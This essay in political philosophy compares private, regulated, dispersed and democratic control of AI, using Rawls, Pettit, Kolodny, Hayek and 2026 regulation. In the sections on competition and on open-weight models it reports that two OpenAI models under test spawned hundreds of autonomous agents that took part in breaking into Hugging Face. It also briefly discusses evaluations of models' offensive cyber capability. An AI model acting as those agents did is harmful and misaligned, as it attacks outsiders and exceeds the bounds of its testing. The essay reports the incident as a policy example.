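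Rawls set three conditions for regulating political speech to protect the fair value of political liberties. The rules must not restrict the content of speech, must not place an undue burden on any political group, and must be a reasonable way to achieve their purpose. A law requiring chatbots to present every party's manifesto on the same terms could meet these conditions, but a law banning them from discussing socialism could not, because it would restrict content. Edmundson doubts that such rules can protect fair value while the largest productive assets remain privately owned.

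No single answer therefore covers all control over AI. OpenAI's decision in October 2026 to make its free model less flattering was mostly an ordinary business decision. A decision about how ChatGPT describes the parties before an election, or about who receives public benefits, would raise the question of fair value. Society A's firm makes both these kinds of political decision, so Rawls's strict order counts against it.

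Gabriel considers a broader requirement from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argues that if a technology has a great enough effect, citizens have a right to be consulted and to influence decisions about it. This could cover chatbots and lending models whether or not they belong to the basic structure. Critics may worry that it would leave too little room for private experiments. Gabriel replies that regulating practices that could interfere with people's freedom protects that freedom. The reply is convincing for systems that people can't avoid, but it is harder to see why a small developer should need public approval for a new chess program. Being consulted is also much less than having a roughly equal chance of influence.

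### Dworkin on impact and influence

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin rejected the idea that a just society would equalize political influence. His 1987 essay on political equality distinguished influence from impact. A person's impact is the difference she can make by her own vote or choice. Her influence also includes the difference she can make by persuading or inducing others. A bricklayer and a newspaper columnist have equal impact in an election because each has one vote, but the columnist probably has more influence.

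Josse explains in *Dworkin and Political Equality* that Dworkin began from the principle that all citizens deserve equal concern. This principle can apply to political procedures or to their results, and Dworkin gave most weight to results. He still wanted equal votes, partly because giving some adults fewer votes would mark them as lesser members of the community. But he saw no reason to want equal influence, which a government could achieve only by holding back citizens who cared more about politics or argued better. He thought that when an unfair fortune gives a millionaire too much influence, the fortune is what should be corrected.

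On Dworkin's view, those who control AI would have to ensure that their systems treat everyone with equal concern, and keep no more than a fair share of the wealth. He also distinguished questions whose right answer depends on what people want from questions whose right answer does not. The majority's preferences should therefore count in deciding how chatty a public information service is, but a court might be the best body to decide whether the service may give worse answers to one race. On this view, society A could be just if the firm's rules were fair.

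His remedy fails when influence comes from control rather than wealth. Even if the owners of A's firm gave away all their profits, they could still tilt the answers that millions of voters read. This influence also differs from the columnist's, because her readers know that she is trying to persuade them and can look for a reply. A follower of Dworkin could solve the problem by counting control over the system as one of the resources to share fairly, but would then have to admit that a fair distribution of money is not enough.

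### Pettit on unchecked power

Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher, objects to power of this kind even when nobody misuses it. His theory, republicanism, is named after an old tradition of thought unrelated to the American party. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) applies the theory to AI and quotes Pettit's definition of domination: one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere, with impunity and at will, in choices the other could make. The standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave still depends on the master's goodwill and will probably adjust his behaviour to keep it.

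Pettit wants people to have power of their own against those who can interfere with them, which he calls "antipower". He does not object to all interference. Someone trying to give up drinking may be grateful to a friend who locks the drinks cupboard. For AI companies, antipower would mean rules they could not change at will, decisions that users could contest before someone independent, and penalties for abuse. A company could remain private and its founder rich. Hamilton adds that national law may be too weak a check on companies that work across many countries and change their products quickly.

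In society A, the firm dominates everyone if nobody can check it, however good its rules are. Society B is better only if its minorities can also challenge what the majority decides. Hamilton notes that a democratic community's moral standards can violate the liberty of some members. He also discusses the philosophers Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who think automation might reduce domination because an algorithm has no will of its own and can replace officials whose decisions depend on their moods and prejudices. But they add that citizens must have equal influence over the people in charge of the algorithm, or it may carry out its makers' will.

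The best objection comes from philosophers such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who measure freedom by the interference people actually face or are likely to face. They would ask what a slave cannot do if the master will never interfere. The bare possibility of interference is also very hard to remove. Any large enough group of voters could oppress the rest if its members agreed to, and a constitution only makes this less likely. Republicans need to explain why a remote possibility of abuse by a company matters more than a remote possibility of abuse by a majority.

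I think this objection refutes the claim that kindness makes no difference. But it does little to excuse unchecked control of AI, because kindness is hard to predict. Lazar points out that Twitter's change of leadership in 2022 showed how easily the intentions behind a platform can change with its owner. Someone who cares only about likely interference still has reason to want checks before the owner changes.

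### Kolodny on being set below another person

Checks on power may not answer every objection to it. A lord who must obey the courts can no longer treat his tenants as he likes, but they still rank below him. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, who developed this idea in two essays in 2014, thinks democracy matters because it prevents some people from ranking below others. Lazar draws on this idea when he argues that one-way power makes a relationship unequal whether the stronger person treats the weaker one well or badly.

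Kolodny thinks people avoid this kind of inferiority when they have an equal opportunity to influence the decisions that govern them. If an AI company's systems govern people's lives, those people should have the same opportunity as its owners to influence the rules, even if the company already publishes its rules, listens to complaints and treats everyone kindly. Citizens of Society A would have reason to resent their $30,000 if it came as an allowance from people who ranked above them, while those in Society B could regard one another as equals even if most never attended a meeting.

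*Democracy and Social Equality* argues from a series of cases that political inequality is at most contingently related to social inequality. We can imagine a village magistrate who can fine her neighbours but whose neighbours treat her as an equal outside court. Her case is a weak guide to frontier AI, though, because her authority is narrow and she applies laws that other people made.

A harder problem is that elected officials also have power over voters. *What Role Can Equality Play in the Justification of Representative Democracy?* (2018) argues that equality gives us good reason to prefer representative government to oligarchy or hereditary monarchy, but also makes representative government inherently problematic, because officials have wide discretion between elections. If unequal power creates superiors and inferiors, the elected bodies in society B rank above its citizens too. Kolodny's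 supporters can reply that voters choose these officials on equal terms and can remove them. This makes B better than A, but it doesn't give an AI regulator's staff and the people they regulate equal power. Kolodny's standard is therefore more useful for comparing ways of controlling AI than for certifying one as fully equal.

### Having enough say

A sufficientarian avoids this difficulty by giving up on equality. In the 1980s the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that it is morally important for everyone to have enough money, but that once everyone does, it doesn't matter if some have more. Someone who takes the same view of power would ask whether each person has enough say to protect her interests and be heard.

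This would require much less of those who control AI. They might have to warn people before making important changes, explain decisions to the people affected, and accept the rulings of an independent appeals body. Citizens would also need a vote that could change the law. If these measures cost little, Society A could adopt them all and keep most of its larger dividend. It would be acceptable for the firm's directors to still have a thousand times more influence than a bus driver, and for an elected regulator to have more than a voter.

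The view that people need enough political power, rather than an equal share, is attractive because most people want a say when something goes wrong but don't want to help write a chatbot's rules. Rawls occasionally uses similar language. He writes that the worth of the political liberties must be approximately equal "or at least sufficiently equal", but by this he means that everyone has a fair opportunity to hold office and influence decisions.

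But how much political say is enough depends on how much other people have. Three meals a day are still enough when a neighbour eats six. A right to speak at a public hearing may be enough when the company on the other side sends one lawyer, but it may be nearly useless when the company's AI systems also draft the official report and answer the public's questions about it. Rawls compares politics to a facility with limited space, where some people's greater influence leaves less room for everyone else's. Sufficientarians could raise the minimum as the most powerful gained influence, but they would then have to limit the gap between the most powerful and everyone else, which their view was meant to avoid.

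## The case for private control under public law

Rawls feared that rich people would dominate politics, but the economists Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman were more afraid that politicians would dominate the economy. People who want to leave AI with the companies that build it can draw on Hayek and Friedman. On this view, companies decide what to build, how their models behave and whom they serve, while public law forbids them to harm others. Furendal notes that no ownership is entirely private, since tax law gives the state part of a company's profits and safety law limits what an owner may do with dangerous machines. The dispute is therefore about how many decisions the law should take over.

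### Separate owners as a check on the state

In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek argued that a millionaire has far less power over his employees than a minor official backed by the force of the state. An employee can look for another job but remains subject to the same police force. Friedman made a related point about dissent in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). A radical who wants to start a newspaper has to persuade only a few of the many people with money, and a paper mill will sell to him as readily as to anyone else. If the state owned the mills and the presses, he would need the government to fund criticism of itself. Friedman concluded that economic power can check political power as long as different people hold the two.

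A government that ran its own frontier models could use them to watch its critics without asking anyone outside the government, whereas a private developer can refuse to help. In early 2026 Anthropic would not let the American military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The policy analyst Dean Ball told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that surveillance mattered in such disputes because officials normally need a warrant to tap a citizen's phone but can often acquire data about her in other ways. A capable model could sort through that data on a scale no team of analysts could match.

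The government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to suspend access to its newest models, and that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. A defender of private control can say that a government laboratory could not have refused at all. But officials needed no new law to cut off access, so a private company's ability to refuse was a fairly weak check.

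The check weakens further when company heads and politicians become allies. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia during a scandal that month, and the board reinstated him eleven days later after President Trump lobbied the directors. Friedman's argument depends on economic and political power staying in different hands, so it gives a society reason to keep AI companies independent of the government, which private ownership alone won't ensure.

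### Competition and scattered knowledge

Customers who dislike how a company runs its model can take their business elsewhere. *Radical Optionality* describes a strong version of this argument, in which competition will lead AI companies to behave responsibly and government intervention is unnecessary or even harmful. Someone who wants private control under law can make the weaker claim that rivals limit what any one company can impose on its customers.

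Competition does little to protect people who aren't customers. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models under test generated more than 700 autonomous agents that took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face could not have protected itself by switching to another company's chatbot, so the case for private control relies on law to address harms to outsiders.

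Hayek also argued that planners cannot know enough to direct an economy well. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) gives the example of a tin shortage. The price rises and thousands of users economize, though hardly any of them know why, and no planner could have gathered what each of them knows about where tin can be spared. Much of what an organization knows about its own work is also hard to gather because it is unwritten, so outsiders cannot easily tell the organization how to use AI. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors having spotted the sepsis first. A central regulator looking at the same test results could also have overestimated the tool.

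This argument favours the people closest to the work, such as the hospital staff. It gives much less support to a frontier developer, which resembles Hayek's planner in writing one set of default rules for hundreds of millions of strangers.

Law can forbid harms without taking over decisions. Hayek compared good laws to a highway code, which tells drivers how to behave on the road but not where to go, and he accepted bans on poisonous substances and limits on working hours. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). This rule fits Hayek's model well because developers may still build anything else the law allows.

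Such a rule is harder to write for a danger that nobody yet understands. Oren Etzioni, an AI entrepreneur who supports some regulation, told Schlott in *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It* that he was "terrified of what the democratic process does" when it regulates out of fear.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a newer argument for leaving these decisions to companies. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but slowly. Electric power did little for measured productivity until factory owners rearranged their buildings around production lines, nearly forty years after the first central generating station. If AI spreads as slowly, legislators will have time to respond with ordinary laws.

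Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience against catastrophic risks, meaning the capacity to absorb harm and keep functioning. For example, governments could screen synthetic biology orders and track dangerous materials, which would help against bioterrorists whether or not they used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licensing developers or banning open-weight models. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, they argue, and a defence that depends on limiting who has the models fails as soon as someone leaks the weights. They also hold that a liberal state should not restrict freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They do not think estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe can justify a licensing system, since these vary wildly and have no firm basis.

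Their later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), gives three signs that an intervention is extraordinary: it acts on anticipated harm, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for that harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these signs an intervention shows, the stronger the justification it needs. An emergency order that blocked a model because criminals might misuse it would show all three. They cite as a warning the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and online banking came to depend on encryption.

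*AI is not normal technology* replies that a gradual start does not make AI continuous with earlier inventions, but accepts that some of the policy conclusions may be right. A legal review in Jotwell points out that the argument is not a reason to oppose laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

The Hugging Face attack is a further difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected AI's risks to come mainly from deployment. OpenAI's agents harmed an outsider during testing, before slow adoption could limit them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that securing test environments and defending websites is the kind of ordinary work they recommend. That is a reasonable answer about remedies, but it means slow adoption gives less protection than their first essay suggested.

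Their argument also gives today's companies only partial support. They object to officials controlling AI, but that doesn't amount to endorsing the few companies that control it now. They count concentrated power among the most serious risks of a normal technology, and they favour open models and more competition.

### What public law now requires

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market, and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The news site Arab48 (2026) lists the main duties. Providers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of models that pose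 "systemic" risks must also run adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models from cyberattack. These further duties also apply to models released under an open licence.

American state laws rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly independent audit for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028.

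| Law | What it touches | What it leaves with the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Monitoring, through documents, tests and incident reports; access, because the Commission can restrict a model in Europe | The model's purpose, its prices, and its behaviour as long as the company manages the risks |
| Illinois SB 315 | Monitoring, through audits, incident reports within 72 hours and an anonymous channel for staff | The content of the safety framework, the behaviour rules and the terms of access |
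| New York RAISE Act | Monitoring, through a published framework and incident reports within 72 hours | The same decisions, and whether to hire an auditor |
| California SB 53 and the 2026 law on verifiers | Monitoring, through a published framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers and state oversight of the organizations that verify AI risks | The behaviour rules, the terms of access and ordinary release decisions |

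These laws mostly affect monitoring. Only the EU's gives a regulator a clear power to take a general-purpose model off the market, and none transfers ownership or dictates a model's purpose. Under the Illinois law, for example, a developer still chooses its model's intended uses and "generally applicable restrictions", though Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the developer must publish both.

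Hayek might approve, but Pettit would ask who can challenge a company that breaks the rules. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, only the state's attorney general can sue in Illinois and New York, because both states' laws bar private lawsuits. California lets employees sue over retaliation. Under the EU's ban on sexual deepfakes, individuals can complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

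The Illinois penalties are also small. Carahsoft, a technology vendor, gives the maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with revenue at the $500 million threshold, the maximum first fine would be 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1 million in rent about every 35 minutes at the full rate of $15 billion a year.

Congress may still change this. The original version of a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have stopped states from adding their own rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November 2026 one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The industry wants a single national standard. Its representative Matt Schruers complains that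 some state laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it.

### Whether competition lasts at the frontier

Competition protects customers only if they can switch to another supplier. Few companies can afford to train frontier models, and those that can are not fully independent of one another. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that large technology companies are among Anthropic's biggest investors, suppliers and customers. Switching may also become harder. *At a glance*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, lists a July 2026 essay by Narayanan and Akash Kapur on the risk of "enterprise lock-in". A person can change chatbots in a minute, but a business that has rebuilt its procedures around one supplier's agents may need months to switch.

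The best reply is that ideas spread quickly. In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. A company that raised its prices or made its service worse would face rivals with models only slightly behind its own. This argument is persuasive for drafting letters or summarizing reports, where a slightly older model will do, but less persuasive for defending a bank against a new kind of cyberattack, where a few months may matter a lot.

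Strong competition can also do harm. A developer that spends an extra two months on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, and Ramzanali and Lenhart note that even chief executives now admit that their race needs guardrails. Defenders of private control answer that this is why they also want public law, since a rule that binds every developer removes the advantage of skipping tests. Their case therefore depends on regulators who can enforce such rules.

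### Whether regulators can keep up

On 6 November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had filed reports but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* uses the Hugging Face attack to illustrate gaps in the reporting duty. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, add that regulation concentrates on the late stages of an AI system's life, after developers have made design choices that are hard to undo. The United States has no expert agency for AI.

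Virkkunen replies that the AI Act covers a model's whole life and that a panel of 60 scientific experts advises the Commission. Audits also reduce what officials need to know, because developers must show that their safety procedures work, not just describe them (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). States can also learn from one another's experiments. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, opposed a proposal to block state laws for three years, calling that period "a lifetime in AI".

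These are good replies to the charge that regulators lack expertise. But Virkkunen also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and more expert officials would not solve that. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the state's 72-hour reporting period begins only when a developer has enough information to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so it doesn't begin if the company fails to notice the incident. Auditors may find some of these failures once they can see the records, but their task is to check whether a developer follows its own safety framework.

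Governments can act quickly, as the Commerce Department did in June, but the department relied on executive discretion, which Hayek wanted to replace with general rules. The European Commission works under such rules, and it did not ask the two companies its specific questions about the summer's incidents until November. A law could combine speed with restraint by letting a regulator suspend a dangerous model on stated grounds, subject to prompt court review. The EU's power to restrict market access comes closest to this, though Virkkunen says enforcement always begins with requests for information.

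## The case for spreading control among many holders

Supporters of dispersal want so many people to hold capable AI that no company or government can cut everyone off or overpower everyone else. They prefer this to depending on regulators to restrain AI companies. Some fear tyranny, while others object to free adults needing a company's permission to use such an important tool, even if the company always grants it.

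### Ways of giving people AI of their own

Releasing a model's weights is the most direct way to disperse control. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, holders can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work, and build on something its maker cannot change or withdraw. This independence can matter in an emergency. When Hugging Face was dealing with a cyberattack, it asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It defended itself with GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. The same freedom from safeguards also helps people who want to do serious harm, which is the main objection to open release.

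Model weights are of little use without the hardware to run them. freeCodeCamp reports that GLM-5 needs about 1,490 gigabytes of memory. That would take 19 chips with 80 gigabytes each, the capacity of an H100, and they would cost about $665,000 at the price per chip of xAI's first Colossus cluster. Compressed versions need less memory but lose some quality. A holder can also rent hardware, but then depends on whoever owns it.

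Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in a 2024 podcast interview that people might one day receive a "universal basic compute" instead of a basic income. Each person would get a share of a future model's computing time to use, sell or donate, for example to cancer research. If about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, as Epoch assumes, dividing them equally would have meant 500 people sharing each one, with just under three minutes a day per person.

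Such shares become more useful when people pool them. A city of a million people would have 2,000 chips. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, these could repeat the training run of Kimi K2.5 in about 12 weeks, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the computation involved. Kimi K2.5 is a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026. The city would still need data, engineers and many trial runs.

But Altman was describing a share of a company's model. The company would still decide what the model refused to do, so people would receive access that they could sell. They would have more control if they received computing capacity and could choose which model to run on it.

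A personally controlled assistant is an AI agent whose weights, memory and instructions belong to its user. It could check her bank's terms or negotiate with her landlord, and neither the bank nor the landlord could change its instructions. But models that fit on a home computer are much weaker than the best models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, which people can often run at home, scores 20 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the leading public model, scores 65. The user must also keep her assistant secure or trust someone else to do it.

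Governments and cities can provide AI systems for people who cannot afford their own. Seger and colleagues describe BLOOM, a language model in 46 languages that more than 1,000 volunteers built over a year with French government funding. Swiss public universities released an open model, Apertus, in 2025. A public system gives a country an alternative if a foreign supplier cuts it off. But the country's government then holds control, and citizens share in it only if they have a say in how the government runs the system.

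### The argument from balance of power

James Madison, defending the proposed American constitution in 1788, wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". The balance-of-power argument applies this idea to AI. A law restrains a powerful party only if someone else can enforce it. If one company or state had AI so much better than everyone else's that it could defeat any attempt at enforcement, the rest of the world would have to rely on its goodwill. If one of several similarly strong holders tried to take over, the others could join forces against it.

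On this argument, control needs only a few holders, as long as no likely alliance among them could outweigh the rest. Four might be enough if they were independent, but even a thousand would be too few if the strongest could defeat all the others together. By Epoch's median estimates, OpenAI had 28 per cent of the compute available to the five leading American developers in December 2025, so it could not outweigh the other four. OpenAI and Google DeepMind together had 54 per cent, enough to outweigh the other three, though compute is only a rough measure of strength.

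A balance can also break down if attack is easier than defence, because each holder then has a reason to strike first. Every new holder adds possible conflicts. Four holders form six pairs that might fight, and twenty form 190. Someone who cares only about preventing tyranny might therefore prefer a few strong, watchful rivals to everyone having a frontier model.

### The argument from equal standing

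The argument from equal standing would apply even if nobody were likely to seize power. It draws on Pettit's argument that people who live under a kindly master are still unfree. If a woman's work, letters and medical questions all pass through a system that a company can alter or withdraw, she depends on that company's goodwill. If she had a good system of her own, she could refuse the company's new terms.

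If this argument is right, control should be spread among far more holders, because a shop assistant's standing matters as much as a president's. But each holder's system can be less capable. The shop assistant's AI need not match the most advanced models, as long as she can turn down the company's offer without serious loss. Someone who follows Kolodny would require more capable systems, since people with weak models might still rank below people with strong ones.

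If four rival states had equally good AI systems and there were no private systems, this would satisfy the balance-of-power argument but leave every citizen dependent on a government. If everyone had a decent home assistant but one company had a vastly better system, people would be more independent in daily life, but nobody could stop the company from taking over. Anyone who accepts both the balance-of-power argument and the argument from personal independence should therefore support having several strong holders and a decent minimum for everyone else.

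Owning a copy of a model also does not correct how the model treats people. Lin's *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice* discusses an algorithm, widely used in American hospitals, that systematically gave fewer medical resources to Black patients. Those patients would be no better off if every hospital owned its copy of the algorithm. Lin warns of "democracy washing", in which the word "democratizing" discourages people from looking closely at who gains power. Separate holders help with this problem only if some of them have the skill and the motive to change the model.

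### How far open-weight models trail

Both arguments depend on the quality of the models that people can hold. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) gives a newer calculation. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. On this measure, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so the result depends partly on the measurement date.

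The gap seems to be wider for cyberattacks. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that a model must attack step by step. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the networks. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the main network it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier at release.

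Later results give little sign that the gap is still closing. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, a newer version of the model AISI tested, that far behind. The Decoder reports that a joint British and American evaluation found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but far behind the leading American models. Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese models could fall nine months behind, because tighter export controls are limiting their developers' access to chips and American companies are making it harder to train new models on the output of their own. Chinese developers may find ways around both obstacles.

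Models released a few months apart can also differ greatly in ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 on the index where Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65. These comparisons leave out unreleased models, and developers can train for well-known tests, so open models may be further behind in practice. This barely weakens the argument from equal standing, since last spring's best model can still read a tenancy agreement. It weakens the balance-of-power argument more, because a holder with a short lead might use it to disable rivals or speed up its own research.

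### The same weights and 10,000 times the compute

Suppose a tenants' association and a property company download the same model, which is small enough to run on one chip. The association has one chip and the company has 10,000. Each wants to find a legal precedent that would settle a dispute in its favour, and each would recognise one on reading it. In the time the association takes to run one search, the company can run 10,000.

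If each of *n* independent searches has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance that one search succeeds | Association, one search | Company, 10,000 searches |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 2 | 50% | Almost 100% |

The company gains most when success is unlikely but possible. If a search works half the time, the association can try again tomorrow, and if the task is beyond the model, extra compute doesn't help. For example, on AISI's main simulated network, which has 32 steps, GLM-5.2 kept pace with a stronger model until step 11 and then stalled, although each run could use 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Real searches also tend to make the same mistakes, so the table overstates the value of running more searches.

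The company has a further advantage when the two compete for attention. If the association can write five submissions to a planning inquiry, the company can write 50,000 and crowd them out. The company can also train a better model, so the two might have equal weights only until it does. At 40 per cent of peak speed, its 10,000 chips could repeat Kimi K2.5's training run in about 17 days, while the association's one chip would need about 460 years.

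Giving everyone the same model weights therefore doesn't give them equal power. The association is still better off than it would be with no model, because it can understand its lease and prepare a case without asking the company for help. But to compete on equal terms, it would need a much larger share of compute, or rules that stopped the company from using its advantage. The planning inquiry could, for instance, accept only one submission from each side, but that rule would come from a public body, not from spreading the weights more widely.

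### Buterin's defensive technology

Low-cost defences can also protect people who have little compute. An ordinary laptop can encrypt a message so well that a state with a million chips cannot read it without stealing the key. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a programme to develop such technologies, which he calls "d/acc", for the acceleration of defensive and decentralized technology. His examples include secure software, better air filtering against pandemics, and Community Notes, the system on Twitter that shows a correction only when users who usually disagree rate it helpful.

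Buterin points to Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and helped its small communities govern themselves. When defence is easy, people don't need to submit to a powerful protector, and additional holders of AI need not make war more likely. His programme therefore answers the main worry about a balance of power. But many tools help both sides. A model that finds software flaws for an owner to repair can also find them for an attacker. There is also no obvious defence, comparable to encryption, against a company that lobbies better or undercuts its competitors.

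In a second essay, in January 2025, Buterin considered what to do if defences did not arrive in time. He favoured making the people who use, deploy or develop AI liable for the harm it does. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would need weekly approval from several international bodies, which could approve all the chips or none. Although Buterin is a decentralizer, he was accepting a great deal of central power, but these bodies could not use it to favour one holder over another.

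### Who decides what to release

Critics say open release leaves the largest companies in charge. The few organizations that can afford to train a strong model decide whether to release it, when, and on what terms. @IT, summarizing an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that Meta moved from its open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, and that Moonshot tightened its licence between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. Alibaba released a model with 27 billion parameters under a permissive licence but restricted commercial use of one with 2.4 trillion. Developers have also begun to wait longer between announcing a model and releasing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons. Developers have their own motives for releasing models, too. Nvidia's models help it sell chips, and Alibaba's attract customers to its cloud service.

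Defenders of open release can reply that companies cannot take back weights they have released, and that no single company controls the supply. Open models kept improving after Meta changed course. In November 2026, Moonshot and the French company Mistral released the weights of their flagship models in the same week, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December.

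This is a good reply to the fear that one company could end dispersal, and people can count on keeping at least the models they already have. It is less reassuring about future models, because rising training costs could lead several companies to stop releasing weights at about the same time, and the old copies would then fall further behind each month. A government could pay for a steady supply of open models, as France did on a small scale with BLOOM, but the public would then need a way to decide together which models to build.

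## The case for democratic control

Supporters of democratic control think the people who live under AI systems should have an equal say in which models to build, and in many other decisions that companies now make alone. A city might vote on whether its police should use face recognition, a panel of citizens might write a chatbot's rules, or the public might own a laboratory outright. These would add to the elections and laws a democracy already has.

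### Reasons to give people a say

The most common argument for democratic control is that consultation makes AI better. Warehouse workers know how fast they can work without getting hurt, so a company that sets the pace by algorithm should do better with their advice. Acosta-Navas and colleagues add that democratic governance is particularly good at avoiding very bad outcomes. Other writers appeal to legitimacy, the idea that people who make rules for everyone need everyone's authorization. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, object that these writers usually explain how to democratize AI but not why.

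Wielinga and Buijsman offer another reason, based on how people treat one another. Studies going back to 1975 have found that people care about being heard and about whether a decision-maker considers their needs, even when the decision goes against them. In a 2019 experiment by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. People thought the algorithm fairer when they could discuss the division and change it, even though 80 per cent of the groups left it as it was. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not have this effect. Wielinga and Buijsman take this as evidence that people value having a voice, but they admit that the participants may just have discovered that the algorithm's division was hard to improve.

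A company could misuse this finding by holding friendly meetings that change nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman's second argument comes from Young and does not depend on how people feel. Young held that others dominate us when they can set the conditions in which we act and we have no such power over them. Search engines, social media feeds and some public systems fit this description. Dutch municipal officials, for example, have introduced algorithms on their own authority. If an elected council ordered such a system, citizens would have an indirect part in the decision, but the system could still oppress a minority whose views the council never heard. Wielinga and Buijsman therefore want the people affected, especially those in groups that others usually ignore, to have representatives whose views carry real weight with decision-makers.

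The checks Pettit wants could leave a company writing its own rules, as long as users could contest them. Young goes further and would give users a share in writing the rules. But her definition also covers much ordinary business. A supermarket that closes at six sets conditions for its customers, and hardly anyone thinks customers should vote on its opening hours. Wielinga and Buijsman limit their argument to systems that significantly shape people's lives, though they leave open how much influence is enough.

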